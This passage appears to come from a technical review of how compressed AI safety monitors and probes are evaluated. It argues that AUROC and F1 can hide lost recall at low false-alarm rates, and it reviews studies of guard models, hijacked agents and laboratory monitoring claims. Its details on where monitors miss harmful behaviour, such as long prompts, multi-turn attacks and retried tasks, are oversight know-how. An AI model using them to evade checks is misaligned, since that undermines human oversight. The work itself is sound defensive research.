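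The failure is clearer for the hijacked agents. The agent attempted each test case ten times, and in 38 cases it carried out the attacker's instruction at least once. Another probe, which averages the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 when every attempt counted separately. It detected none of the 38 cases at the 5% threshold and four at the 10% threshold. However, the AUROC counts attempts while the recall counts cases, so a case with nine hijacked attempts counts nine times toward the AUROC and once toward the recall. Gao omits this probe from the chart of AUROC against recall. The probe in the table has an AUROC of only 0.803, calculated over whole cases, so its poor recall is less surprising.

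The thresholds also failed to carry over to the test set. Those meant to keep false alarms below 10% produced 18.7% for the probe (14 of the 75 cases with a harmless attempt) and 20.0% for the text and joint monitors (15 of 75). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probe would have had a 0.2% chance of raising that many. A monitor's AUROC on the test set doesn't show this, because it doesn't depend on the chosen threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. With thresholds set for a 5% FPR on curated harmless instructions, one detector flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model it was reading.

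The browser-agent setting had only 23 harmless calibration cases, too few to certify even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate. The monitor therefore had no threshold and raised no alarms, despite its AUROC of 0.874. Gao reports this as an abstention because a false-alarm rate of zero would look like a success.

AUROC can even be higher for the worse alarm. In the refusal setting, Gao retrained the probe to maximise partial AUC for FPRs up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% threshold its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This result is exploratory because Gao had already seen the test results. A similar attempt at the 5% threshold cut recall from 72% to 57%, so training on partial AUC doesn't reliably fix the problem.

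Gao lists other limits. The first two settings reuse benchmarks whose results were already known. The two agent settings had fewer test cases than Gao had required in advance, and each used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. The hijacking test covers only one type of attack. Nobody measured the cost of reviewing an alarm or tried to evade the monitors. The four settings are not a random sample, so they show that a high AUROC can accompany a poor alarm but not how often this happens.

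### Several chances to raise a false alarm

A long task makes the usable part of the ROC curve narrower still. In Gao's earlier example, a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step became 40% over ten independent steps, and over twenty it reaches 64%. A company that can accept false alarms on 5% of harmless tasks therefore needs a much lower FPR at each step:

FPR per step = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/n)

The table applies this to the two normal-model monitors, assuming that each harmful task has one harmful step.

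| Steps per task | FPR allowed per step | Teacher's recall (d' = 3) | Student's recall (d' = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 91% | 64% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 67% | 29% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 47% | 14% |

Neither monitor's AUROC over individual steps changes with task length. But the teacher catches 1.4 times as many harmful steps as the student in one-step tasks and more than three times as many in 50-step tasks. An engineer who compares them on single steps will underestimate how much detection is lost in long tasks by replacing the teacher with the student. If false alarms tend to fall in the same tasks, the FPR per step can be higher.

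Gao's agents show a similar effect when a system retries a task. At the 5% threshold, the text monitor caught 36% of hijacked cases when only the first attempt at each case was counted, 19% with three attempts, 9% with five and 5% with ten. Each extra attempt makes a high score from harmless behaviour more likely, which raises the threshold. The trend is uncertain because the first attempt included only 14 hijacked cases, and recall for other single attempts was as low as 5%.

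*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) points out that a monitor that scores each token can do well on metrics pooled over all tokens by reacting after the failure is visible. Such a monitor may be good enough for reviewing finished transcripts, but it can't stop an agent before it acts.

### Probes moved to another model

A company that changes its chatbot normally has to train a new probe. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) presents a method meant to avoid this. The method represents each text by the angles between its activations and those of 600 fixed example texts, called anchors. Because every model can process the same anchors, a probe trained on these angles in one model can run on another.

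The safety test used six open models and two sets of prompts, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. Llama Guard 3 8B labelled the models' answers as safe or unsafe, and the probes were trained on those labels. The results therefore measure agreement with Llama Guard rather than with human judgement.

| Probe | BeaverTails: AUROC | BeaverTails: recall at 10% FPR | Toxic-chat: AUROC | Toxic-chat: recall at 10% FPR |
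|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, same model | 0.965 | 86.0% | 0.886 | 68.6% |
| Anchored, same model | 0.949 | 82.0% | 0.875 | 65.9% |
| Anchored, moved to another model | 0.811 | 55.4% | 0.816 | 47.7% |
| Anchored, moved, best source model chosen | 0.864 | 63.5% | 0.836 | 53.0% |

On BeaverTails, recall falls from 86.0% for a standard probe to 55.4% for one moved directly from another model. About 4 points of the drop come from switching to anchors and the other 27 from the move. For the last row, Bakker and Louizos chose which model's probe to move by testing the candidates on other models. They report that the probes chosen this way keep 85% of the same-model AUROC's margin above chance, averaged over the two datasets. The same calculation for recall, where chance is 10%, gives about 76%.

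Much of the difference between the two metrics comes from their different scales. In the normal model, when AUROC falls from 0.949 to 0.811, recall at a 10% FPR falls from 85% to 49%, so a reader could have predicted roughly the observed loss in recall from the fall in AUROC.

In another experiment, they moved probes to a new model and from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat at the same time, then replaced the BeaverTails anchors with a mixture from both datasets. After the replacement, AUROC barely changed, from 0.707 to 0.704, but recall at a 10% FPR rose from 24.9% to 35.5%. They give no uncertainty interval for the rise in recall, and a 10% FPR is far too high for many monitors.

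### AUROC within conversations and across them

Suppose a monitor gives high scores to every message in a conversation about chemistry and low scores to every message in one about cooking. In the chemistry conversation, a harmful message scores 0.9 and a harmless one 0.8. In the cooking conversation, a harmful message scores 0.4 and a harmless one 0.3. The AUROC within each conversation is 1. Pooling the messages lowers the AUROC to 0.75, because the harmful cooking message ranks below the harmless chemistry message. No single threshold can catch both harmful messages without also flagging the harmless chemistry message.

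*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests whether a monitor can tell a true account of a conversation from up to eight altered ones by reading a natural language autoencoder's explanation. The autoencoder is a pair of models, one of which explains another model's activations in English. The study averages the AUROCs of individual conversations, which amounts to allowing a different threshold for each. The paper explains that a deployed monitor has to use one threshold for all conversations, so its performance depends on the pooled AUROC, which the study doesn't measure.

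A judge that read the full transcript had an average within-conversation AUROC of 0.999. When it read the explanation instead, its AUROC was 0.615, barely above the 0.563 it got with an explanation from another conversation. Even the 0.999 doesn't show that a fixed threshold would work, because the judge only named the best account in each group and gave no score that could be compared between conversations.

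Pooled AUROC can mislead in the other direction. If λ is the share of pairs in which both cases come from the same group, such as one conversation or one task, then, as *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) sets out,

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUROC between groups

λ is often tiny. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) studied whether a language model's confidence in its tokens predicts correct reasoning. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, but among answers to the same question it was 0.583, because 99% of the pairs compared answers to different questions. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a predictor that knew how hard each task was, and nothing about the agent's current attempt, had a pooled AUROC of 0.945. Within tasks, its AUROC was exactly 0.5.

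Neither of those studies tested safety monitors, but the same arithmetic applies to them. If 1% of pairs share a subject and compression cuts a monitor's AUROC within subjects from 0.9 to 0.5, the pooled AUROC falls by only 0.004. The student may have learned to recognise dangerous subjects without recognising dangerous requests. Harmless questions on those subjects are likely to score highest among all harmless traffic, and they determine the threshold at a low FPR. The student could therefore lose much of its recall at a low FPR while its pooled AUROC hardly changed. A company that uses one threshold needs pooled results to know how the monitor will perform at that threshold, but it also needs within-subject results to check whether the score distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones on the same subject.

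### What a high AUROC supports

Gao grades claims about a probe by the evidence they need. A good AUROC on held-out data shows that the activations contain information about the target. To show that the probe adds something useful, a developer must also compare it with a capable monitor that reads the same text at the same moment. To show that the probe works as an alarm, the developer also needs a threshold fixed in advance, measured false alarms per task, enough harmful and harmless cases, and a check that the threshold holds on new traffic. None of the four settings met the standard for an alarm.

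A high AUROC is a good reason to keep testing a monitor, and it can support using the monitor as a first stage that tolerates many false positives. On traffic like the test set, an AUROC of 0.98 guarantees at least 90% recall at a 20% FPR, but it guarantees no minimum recall at a 1% FPR. At that lower rate, a student may catch far fewer harmful cases than its teacher even when their AUROCs are equal.

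## Read published claims about compressed monitors

A company choosing a small guard model, or a reviewer judging a laboratory's safeguards, usually has only the published figures. These may show that a student makes about as many errors as its teacher, but not whether it ranks cases as well. The evidence here comes from safety monitors, except for GateWatch, which its developers tested on general text classification.

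### F1 without the mix of cases

In 2024, Fedorov and colleagues at Meta reported that Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, their 440 MB guard model, had safety scores comparable to or better than those of a model seven times its size. That larger model was Llama Guard 3-1B, which is itself small. The paper's method section names the teacher as Llama Guard 3-8B (the introduction says Llama Guard 2-8B). In most languages, Llama Guard 3-8B did better than both small models. Here are F1 and the false positive rate (FPR) for five of the nine languages tested:

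| Language | Llama Guard 3-8B | Llama Guard 3-1B | Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.939, 4.0% | 0.899, 9.0% | 0.904, 8.4% |
| French | 0.943, 3.6% | 0.939, 1.2% | 0.873, 7.2% |
| German | 0.877, 3.2% | 0.851, 6.0% | 0.847, 13.5% |
| Portuguese | 0.860, 6.0% | 0.798, 10.8% | 0.844, 11.2% |
| Indonesian | 0.915, 4.8% | 0.875, 8.3% | 0.833, 12.1% |

The introduction claims that the compressed model beats Llama Guard 3-1B on both F1 and FPR in English and in five of the eight other languages. The paper's results support this only for English. The compressed model's FPR is the same in two of the other eight languages and higher in six. In German, the F1 scores are almost equal, but the compressed model flags more than twice as much harmless text.

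The paper doesn't report recall. A reader could calculate it from F1 and the FPR, F, but would need to know r, the number of harmless test cases for each harmful one:

recall = F1 × (1 + rF) / (2 − F1)

Fedorov and colleagues used an internal test set and don't report its ratio of harmless to harmful cases. If it had equal numbers of each, English recall would be 92% for the 8B teacher and 89% for the compressed student. If it had 1.8 harmless cases for each harmful one, both would have a recall of 95%, and the student would still have twice the teacher's FPR. That would be a clear example of equal recall hiding worse discrimination, but the published figures aren't enough to tell whether it happened.

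An internal test set can also make a small model look closer to a large one than it is on other data. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) lists F1 scores for many guard models on public test sets. Llama Guard 3-1B scores 0.496 on AEGIS2.0 and 0.472 on WildGuardMix, while the 8B model scores 0.773 and 0.768. The gap was only 0.04 on Meta's English test. F1 alone doesn't show whether the 1B model ranks the public prompts badly or just flags too few of them. The paper gives no scores for the compressed version.

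Islam and colleagues' own student, LR-Guard, replaces a teacher that writes out a harmless and a harmful reading of each prompt and then weighs them. The student does this with 32 learned tokens in a single pass and answers 19 times as fast. The researchers trained three versions on different datasets and tested each on three test sets. The student had the higher F1 in six of the nine comparisons, and the two models' scores never differed by more than 1.5 points. That is good evidence that the student's verdicts are about as accurate as the teacher's on these prompts, but it doesn't show how either would perform at a 1% FPR. LR-Guard's training uses the probabilities that both models give to the labels "safe" and "unsafe", so the researchers had the scores needed to compute an AUROC for each.

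*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) also reports only F1 for its small LEG guard models, the smallest of which has 22 million parameters. Islam and colleagues' list shows why one test set isn't enough to choose between such models. A LEG model trained on AEGIS2.0 scores higher than a larger guard built on Llama 3.1 on the AEGIS2.0 test set (0.875 against 0.868), but lower on WildGuardMix (0.790 against 0.821).

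### F1 beside a ranking metric

*HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) reports much more useful results, giving both F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) for a teacher and nine students. The teacher was Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues trained the students on WildGuardMix and on 100,000 harmful instructions written by another language model, with responses that the teacher labelled. They tested every model on four public benchmarks.

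Their main student, a DeBERTa model with 435 million parameters, had a higher average F1 than the teacher (0.736 against 0.708) and a higher average AUPRC (0.836 against 0.772). On these benchmarks, then, there is no sign that compression cost it any ranking ability overall. The other students are more revealing. These are results for five of the ten models on WildGuardMix:

| Monitor | Parameters | F1 | AUPRC |
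|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.685 | 0.813 |
| DeBERTa-large | 435 million | 0.758 | 0.827 |
| DeBERTa-small | 142 million | 0.697 | 0.786 |
| DeBERTa-xsmall | 71 million | 0.703 | 0.760 |
| Qwen2 | 494 million | 0.705 | 0.714 |

Seven of the nine students beat the teacher's F1 on this benchmark but had a lower AUPRC. (The paper's cost comparison gives the teacher's F1 as 0.700, which would reduce the number to five.) The difference in AUPRC is less than 0.01 for two of the seven and 0.099 for Qwen2. A company that chose Qwen2 for its F1 would get a monitor that is worse than the teacher at putting harmful cases at the top of a review queue.

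The threshold is the likely reason. The students had trained on other examples from WildGuardMix, so their default threshold probably suited that dataset better than the teacher's did. Setting a new threshold for the teacher might raise its F1 above Qwen2's. Lee and colleagues report neither recall nor FPR, so readers can't tell which operating points Qwen2 has lost. They also don't report AUROC, which can be the same for two monitors with different AUPRCs.

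On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, the pattern is reversed. The main student's F1 is much lower than the teacher's (0.724 against 0.806), but its AUPRC is nearly the same (0.879 against 0.887), so a badly placed threshold could explain most of the F1 gap. The paper's text says the student has the higher AUPRC, but its table shows the teacher ahead.

Lee and colleagues also tested soft labels from the teacher at several temperatures, but hard labels gave the best average AUPRC. Although hard labels discard the teacher's ordering of cases, a student can still learn to rank well from them, at least when it also trains on a dataset's own labels, as these students did.

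WildGuard, another guard model in the comparison, has an F1 but no AUPRC because its software returns no probability of harm.

### Accuracy of a yes-or-no circuit

GateWatch compresses a probe into a logic circuit. The original probe uses 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. A GateWatch circuit uses about four of these features, joined by up to five logic gates. It needs 26 KiB of memory, compared with about 113 MiB for the original. Spanioli and David tested GateWatch's speed with 1,000 classifiers at once.

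Across 24 tasks, the circuits were 80.5% accurate on average and the original probes 81.7%. The difference isn't statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 1.3, so the test doesn't establish that they are equally accurate. The circuits could also use all tokens and all 42 layers of the monitored model, while the original probes used only the last token at one layer. When both were limited to that token and layer, the circuits were 7.6 points less accurate.

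The average combines two kinds of task with opposite results. On 13 tasks that depend on what a text contains, such as spam detection, the circuits beat the original probes by 2.6 points. On 11 tasks that depend on how parts of a text relate, such as whether one sentence follows from another, the circuits trailed by 5.6 points. Some monitoring tasks are of the second kind, such as checking whether an agent's report matches its test results.

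Each circuit answers yes or no, so it has only one operating point, which accuracy alone doesn't reveal. Spanioli and David leave tests on real monitoring traffic to future work.

### One weighted error for nine kinds of data

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most detailed error rates of any study here. Their monitors check prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. The study compares probes on that model's activations with judges made by prompting three Gemini models.

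To set a probe's threshold, they minimised a weighted average of its error rates on validation data:

weighted error = Σ(w × error rate) / Σw

Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions that look like attacks a weight of 2. They chose these weights because they wanted almost no false alarms on ordinary prompts and real attacks are very rare. They first gave misses a weight of 1, but raised it because the probes missed too many attacks. The validation data contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, so only the first two weights applied. Lowering the threshold was therefore worthwhile only if it caught more than ten extra percentage points of attacks for each extra percentage point of false alarms.

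The same weights produce a single overall test error across nine datasets. The table gives that figure and four of the error rates used to calculate it. The long prompts are mostly code, and the harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens.

| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | Misses, short attacks | False alarms, long prompts | Misses, long attacks | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
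| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 8.6% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.7% | 11.4% | 0.2% | 55.4% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, mean-pooled | 1.05% | 13.7% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 0.7% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% |

Flash and the smaller Flash Lite perform similarly on short attacks, but Flash Lite misses nine times as many long ones. Flash Lite also raises fewer false alarms on long prompts, so a stricter criterion could explain part of the difference, though probably only a small part. With the equal-spread formula, d' is about 4.2 on short prompts and 4.0 on long ones for Flash, and 3.6 and 2.7 for Flash Lite. If Flash were as strict as Flash Lite on long prompts, it would still catch about 88% of the attacks, compared with Flash Lite's 45%. These estimates are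 rough because they depend on six false alarms by Flash and two by Flash Lite among 812 harmless long prompts.

The mean-pooled linear probe did even worse. It flagged 0.9% of long attacks and 0.5% of harmless long prompts, so at its threshold it hardly distinguished between them. This fits the earlier calculation on averaging over long texts.

The attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, shows how a summary figure can hide such a loss. Its weighted error is slightly lower than Flash Lite's, but it misses 88% of long attacks. In the results that give misses a weight of 1, the probe and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the same weighted error, 0.94%, but the probe misses 92% of long attacks and Gemini 2.5 Pro misses 13%.

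AUROC on short inputs might not have revealed the problem either. Kramár and colleagues retrained their probe designs on public text-classification tasks, using the open model Gemma 2 9B. The attention probe had the highest median AUROC, 0.983. The design they selected for further tests, which scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score, had 0.979. An engineer choosing by AUROC on short texts would have picked the design that failed on long ones, though the comparison is indirect because the tasks and the model were different. Training the attention probe on long prompts reduced its misses on them to 1.3%, at 22 times the training cost.

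The selected probe and Flash both miss 8.6% of short attacks, but the probe raises about twice as many false alarms on ordinary prompts. It also misses 26% of attacks spread over several turns, while Flash misses 14%. A reader who saw only the matching recall on short attacks would overrate the probe. The two can't be compared on AUROC because the prompted judges, including Flash, return only verdicts. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts for the judges. These changed the judges' operating points, but none reduced both misses and false alarms.

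The study's cascade passes prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those scored above an upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. At its best setting, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of Flash's cost. The study reports sending 8% of prompts to Flash in one place and about 3% in another.

This result warrants caution because the confidence intervals are wide and mostly overlap. The researchers also chose the best setting using test results, which they consider acceptable because they varied only one setting. They trained each probe design with 100 random seeds and kept the version with the lowest validation error, so a company that trains a probe once may do worse. The cascade's headline result is again a weighted error, so it doesn't show whether the cascade catches attacks that the probe confidently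 scores low.

### Small monitors trained to reason about agents

Most small monitors are trained to give a verdict or a score directly. In 2026, researchers trained open models to reason about an AI agent's conduct before scoring it, a method they call deliberative monitoring. The monitor reads the agent's actions but not its private reasoning. It lists the evidence, gives the most innocent explanation and then the most worrying one, and finally assigns a score.

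Gemini 2.5 Pro, the teacher, wrote example assessments for up to 8,700 agent transcripts. When its score disagreed with the known label, the researchers had it try again with a hint about the label. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then removed the weaker assessments, and the students learned to reproduce the rest. A second training stage rewarded students for scoring harmful transcripts above harmless ones, among other things, but it added little.

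The best student, built on Qwen3.5-27B, ranked cases better than its teacher on average over six datasets it wasn't trained on. The hints help explain this, because they gave the student access to correct labels that the teacher alone didn't have. The student also beat three small commercial models that the researchers had only prompted. Larger models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, ranked cases better than the student but cost much more to run.

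These researchers report two ranking metrics, AUROC and partial AUROC for FPRs up to 20%. That range suits a monitor that screens cases for a more expensive one. It provides little information about a monitor that raises alarms directly, because FPRs below 1% make up only a twentieth of the range.

### Which comparisons allow a judgement about ranking

| Source | Teacher or original | Student | Metrics given | Harmless data | Can a reader judge ranking? |
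|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fedorov and colleagues | Llama Guard 3-8B | Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | F1 and FPR | Internal; size and mix not given | No, only one incomplete operating point |
| Islam and colleagues | Guard that writes out its reasoning | LR-Guard | F1 | Prompts in three public test sets | No |
| *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* | Larger guards, for comparison | LEG | F1 | Prompts in public test sets | No |
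| Lee and colleagues | Llama Guard 3, 8B | Nine small models | F1 and AUPRC | Cases in four public benchmarks | Partly; no recall at a stated FPR |
| Spanioli and David | Probe with 16,384 features | GateWatch | Accuracy | None from monitoring; 24 general tasks | No |
| Kramár and colleagues | Prompted Gemini judges | Probes | Misses and false alarms by type of data | Ordinary traffic, hard cases and long prompts | Partly; one operating point for each type |
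| Deliberative monitors | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | AUROC and partial AUROC | Agent transcripts in six datasets | Yes, but not at very low FPRs |
| Bakker and Louizos | Probe trained on the same model | Probe moved from another model | AUROC and recall at 10% FPR | Prompts in two public datasets | Yes, but not at very low FPRs |

None of these comparisons shows a student that matches its teacher's recall but has a lower AUROC. Most couldn't have shown it, because they don't report both metrics for both monitors. Bakker and Louizos's study does, and both metrics fell.

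Two published results come close to showing a threshold metric hiding lost discrimination. Lee and colleagues' Qwen2 student has a higher F1 than its teacher but a much lower AUPRC, and Kramár and colleagues' selected probe matches Flash's recall on short attacks with about twice the false alarms. Similarly, da Cruz Filho and colleagues' DistilBERT student had higher recall than its teacher but a lower estimated d'. By contrast, Anthropic's study of low-compute first stages for a cascade measured performance at low FPRs directly and found no significant loss. Equal recall can mathematically hide worse ranking, but how often it does so in compressed safety monitors is unknown because so few developers publish the figures that would reveal it.

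### Laboratories' claims about their own monitoring

AI companies also cite monitoring as evidence that their models are safe to use. The documents that make this claim usually have no teacher and student to compare, but readers still need the same information about recall, false alarms and thresholds.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is low. It claims that other safeguards would be "likely" to prevent such harm if a model were misaligned in ways that are known or that appear only in some contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent it if the misalignment were unknown and pervasive. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors internal use of its models. It covers automated monitors that read transcripts after the event, evaluations of those monitors, and classifiers that block actions.

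To support a claim like this, an evaluation has to show how often the monitor detects the harmful behaviour in question at the threshold the company actually uses, and how many of its alarms people examine. Workload figures can't replace this evidence. Pistillo and colleagues reported that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 internal transcripts a week and that people read about 50. We can't calculate recall from these figures without knowing how many harmful transcripts the monitors missed, or the FPR without knowing how many of the flagged transcripts were harmless.

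METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

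The reviewers had access to Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who treats published examples as a fair sample can easily overrate a company's monitoring. If a company's monitors caught 20 of 30 harmful incidents, and the company published 18 of the catches and two of the misses, a reader would calculate a recall of 90%, when the true figure is 67%.

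Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report, so it is a judgement about Anthropic's evidence rather than a new test of the monitors. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The review supports asking for better evidence about the monitors, but it doesn't provide a recall or false positive rate for comparing them with a cheaper replacement.

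## Repair, re-test or reject the student

An engineer with both monitors' scores can find out what compression damaged and choose a suitable remedy. The first step is to compare the two ROC curves over the false positive rates (FPRs) the company might use.

| Test result | Likely damage | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The curves match within a margin set beforehand, but recall and FPR have moved | The old threshold no longer suits the scores | Reset the threshold |
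| The curves match, but the scores are wrong when read as probabilities | The score scale has changed | Rescale the scores, then reset the threshold |
| The student's curve is lower at the FPRs in use | Cases have changed order | Retrain the student, give it an easier job or reject it |
| The interval for the difference is too wide to tell | Unknown | Test more cases |

### Why rescaling can't restore the order

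Let g be any strictly increasing function. Then g(x) > g(y) exactly when x > y, and g(x) = g(y) exactly when x = y, so

P(g(S+) > g(S-)) + 0.5 P(g(S+) = g(S-)) = P(S+ > S-) + 0.5 P(S+ = S-)

A strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, so no temperature, added constant or other adjustment of this kind can repair a student that ranks cases badly.

Isotonic regression can seem to break this rule because it merges scores, so it isn't strictly increasing. In the earlier ten-case example, it would raise the student's AUROC from 0.625 to 0.792 without moving any case past another. The gain comes from turning wrongly ordered pairs into ties, which AUROC counts as half correct.

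Adjusting scores separately for each group can change the order of the pooled cases. In the earlier example of a chemistry and a cooking conversation, subtracting 0.5 from the chemistry scores would raise the pooled AUROC from 0.75 to 1. This works only if the system can tell which group a case belongs to when scoring it.

### Order kept: reset the threshold or rescale

The best measurements of a threshold failing while the monitor still ranks inputs well come from updates to the monitored model, not from compression. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold for a 1% false-positive rate (FPR), and then replaced the monitored model with an updated version. In 18 comparisons across 16 public updates, the FPR at least doubled in ten, fell by more than half in one and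 changed less in the other seven.

The largest rise in FPR came from replacing Mistral-7B's base model with its instruction-tuned version. On one dataset, FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. Updating to a later Mistral version had the opposite effect, with recall dropping from 73.8% to 36.5% and AUROC almost unchanged.

To repair a probe, Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and reset the threshold to the top 1% of those scores. In the nine comparisons where they report this repair, the average FPR returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The stored prompts must really be harmless, because ten harmful ones could fill the top 1% and push the threshold above every harmless score.

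Resetting the threshold also reveals any remaining loss in how well the monitor ranks examples. On a second dataset, the Mistral update lowered AUROC by just 0.004, but recall at a 1% FPR was 62.6% after the reset, compared with 71.3% before the update.

If another part of the system reads the scores as probabilities, the engineer should rescale them too. This is usually done by fitting two constants, a > 0 and b, on labelled cases outside the test set and replacing each log-odds z with az + b. For the earlier student whose log-odds were a quarter of its teacher's, a = 4 and b = 0 restore a score of 0.85 to 0.999. If half the fitting cases are harmful but only one production case in 1,000 is, the engineer must also subtract about 6.9 from each rescaled log-odds. Rescaling with a single temperature removed most of the calibration error in Khan and Tiwari's shortened model, and a new threshold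 recovered much of the accuracy in Zhou's collision study.

### Set the threshold with a guarantee

Risk control is a way to choose a threshold that keeps an error rate within a set limit. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) apply it to monitors that score an answer or conversation step by step and raise an alarm the first time a score crosses the threshold. They count at most one false alarm per conversation.

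Suppose a candidate threshold raises k false alarms on n harmless calibration cases, and the company wants an FPR of at most ε. The weaker of their two guarantees holds on average over possible calibration sets. It takes the lowest threshold that satisfies

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

With 1,000 cases and a 1% limit, this allows nine false alarms. The true FPR would still exceed 1% for about 46% of calibration sets, because the guarantee covers only the average.

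The stronger guarantee, like the earlier certification of an FPR, holds with a chosen confidence such as 95%. At that level, an exact binomial calculation allows four false alarms, and the more cautious bound that Schirmer and colleagues use allows three. With four allowed, the d' = 3 teacher would typically catch about 66% of harmful cases, compared with 75% under the weaker guarantee.

Both guarantees need labelled calibration cases that are exchangeable with future traffic, which roughly means that the cases and the traffic come from the same source and their order carries no information. New kinds of users, a new chatbot or attackers who adapt can break this assumption.

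A guaranteed FPR also does not guarantee high recall. Schirmer and colleagues used the token probabilities of a model writing a maths solution in place of a 7-billion-parameter model that graded each step. Those probabilities take almost no extra compute, but recall fell from above 90% to about 50%, with false alarms near 30% for both. The company can instead use the same method to limit misses, but a student that ranks inputs badly will then raise many more false alarms.

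### Order lost: what retraining can do

The evidence is mixed for soft labels, an obvious remedy when the student learned from hard ones. They changed the ranking only slightly in Abbasi's tests, and Lee and colleagues got better results from hard labels.

Other evidence comes from outside safety monitoring. *Pool-Select-Refine for Allocation-Aware Generative Dataset Distillation* (2026) found that soft labels gave image classifiers equal or better accuracy, but it didn't measure ranking. *ADS-C* (2026), also on image classifiers, found that soft labels hardly improved on verdicts when overconfident teachers' outputs weren't softened, which matches Abbasi's result at T = 1. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) improved small students by training a probe on the teacher's internal states and using the probe's probabilities as soft labels.

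Whatever labels the student learns from, the engineer should check which version of the teacher produced them. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues ran their teacher at 4-bit precision to fit a small graphics card, so their students learned from a model that was itself compressed.

Another remedy trains directly on order. A pairwise loss takes a harmful case with score s+ and a harmless one with score s-, and penalises the model unless s+ is higher by a margin m. Two common versions are

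hinge = max(0, m − (s+ − s-))

squared hinge = max(0, m − (s+ − s-))²

Hinge loss gives every pair that falls short of the margin the same size of gradient, while squared hinge loss gives a larger gradient the further a pair falls short. With a margin of m = 1, squared hinge gives a pair in the wrong order by 3 a gradient 3.3 times as large as a pair in the wrong order by 0.2.

In *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared these pairwise losses with cross-entropy, the ordinary loss that treats cases one at a time. They used eight image tasks and eight language tasks, none of them safety monitoring. On the language tasks with Qwen2.5-1.5B, squared hinge beat cross-entropy on AUROC in three of the eight, by at most 1.9 points, and trailed by at most 0.4 points in the others. Plain hinge did far worse on one task about whether a sentence contradicts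 another, where its AUROC was 52%, compared with 72% for cross-entropy. Training with cross-entropy and then switching to hinge raised it to 70%. An engineer who tries a pairwise loss should therefore start from a student that already works, and expect a modest gain.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) proves that pairwise training lowers the false positive rate at every level of recall, but the proof assumes that the training has moved the two classes further apart, which is most of what a tester would want to establish.

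AUROC weights all pairs equally, so training with a pairwise loss may mostly improve the ranking of pairs far below the threshold. The engineer can restrict the loss to the highest-scoring harmless cases in each batch. Gao's two attempts at training for low FPRs helped at one threshold and hurt at the other, so this remedy needs to be tested at the planned FPR.

If the errors cluster in a rare kind of harm or in harmless cases that look harmful, adding examples of those cases addresses the cause more directly than using a new loss. Extra labels have limits when the student is a probe, because a probe relies on the monitored model to represent the distinction. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes to recognise true statements from the activations of the open model OLMo-3. With a million labels each, the probe on the 7-billion-parameter base model had an error of 0.111, and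 the probe on the 32-billion-parameter base model had an error of 0.072.

A judge that returns verdicts may need no retraining. Reading its token probabilities can recover an order that the verdicts hid, as Shin found.

### Distil the ranking itself

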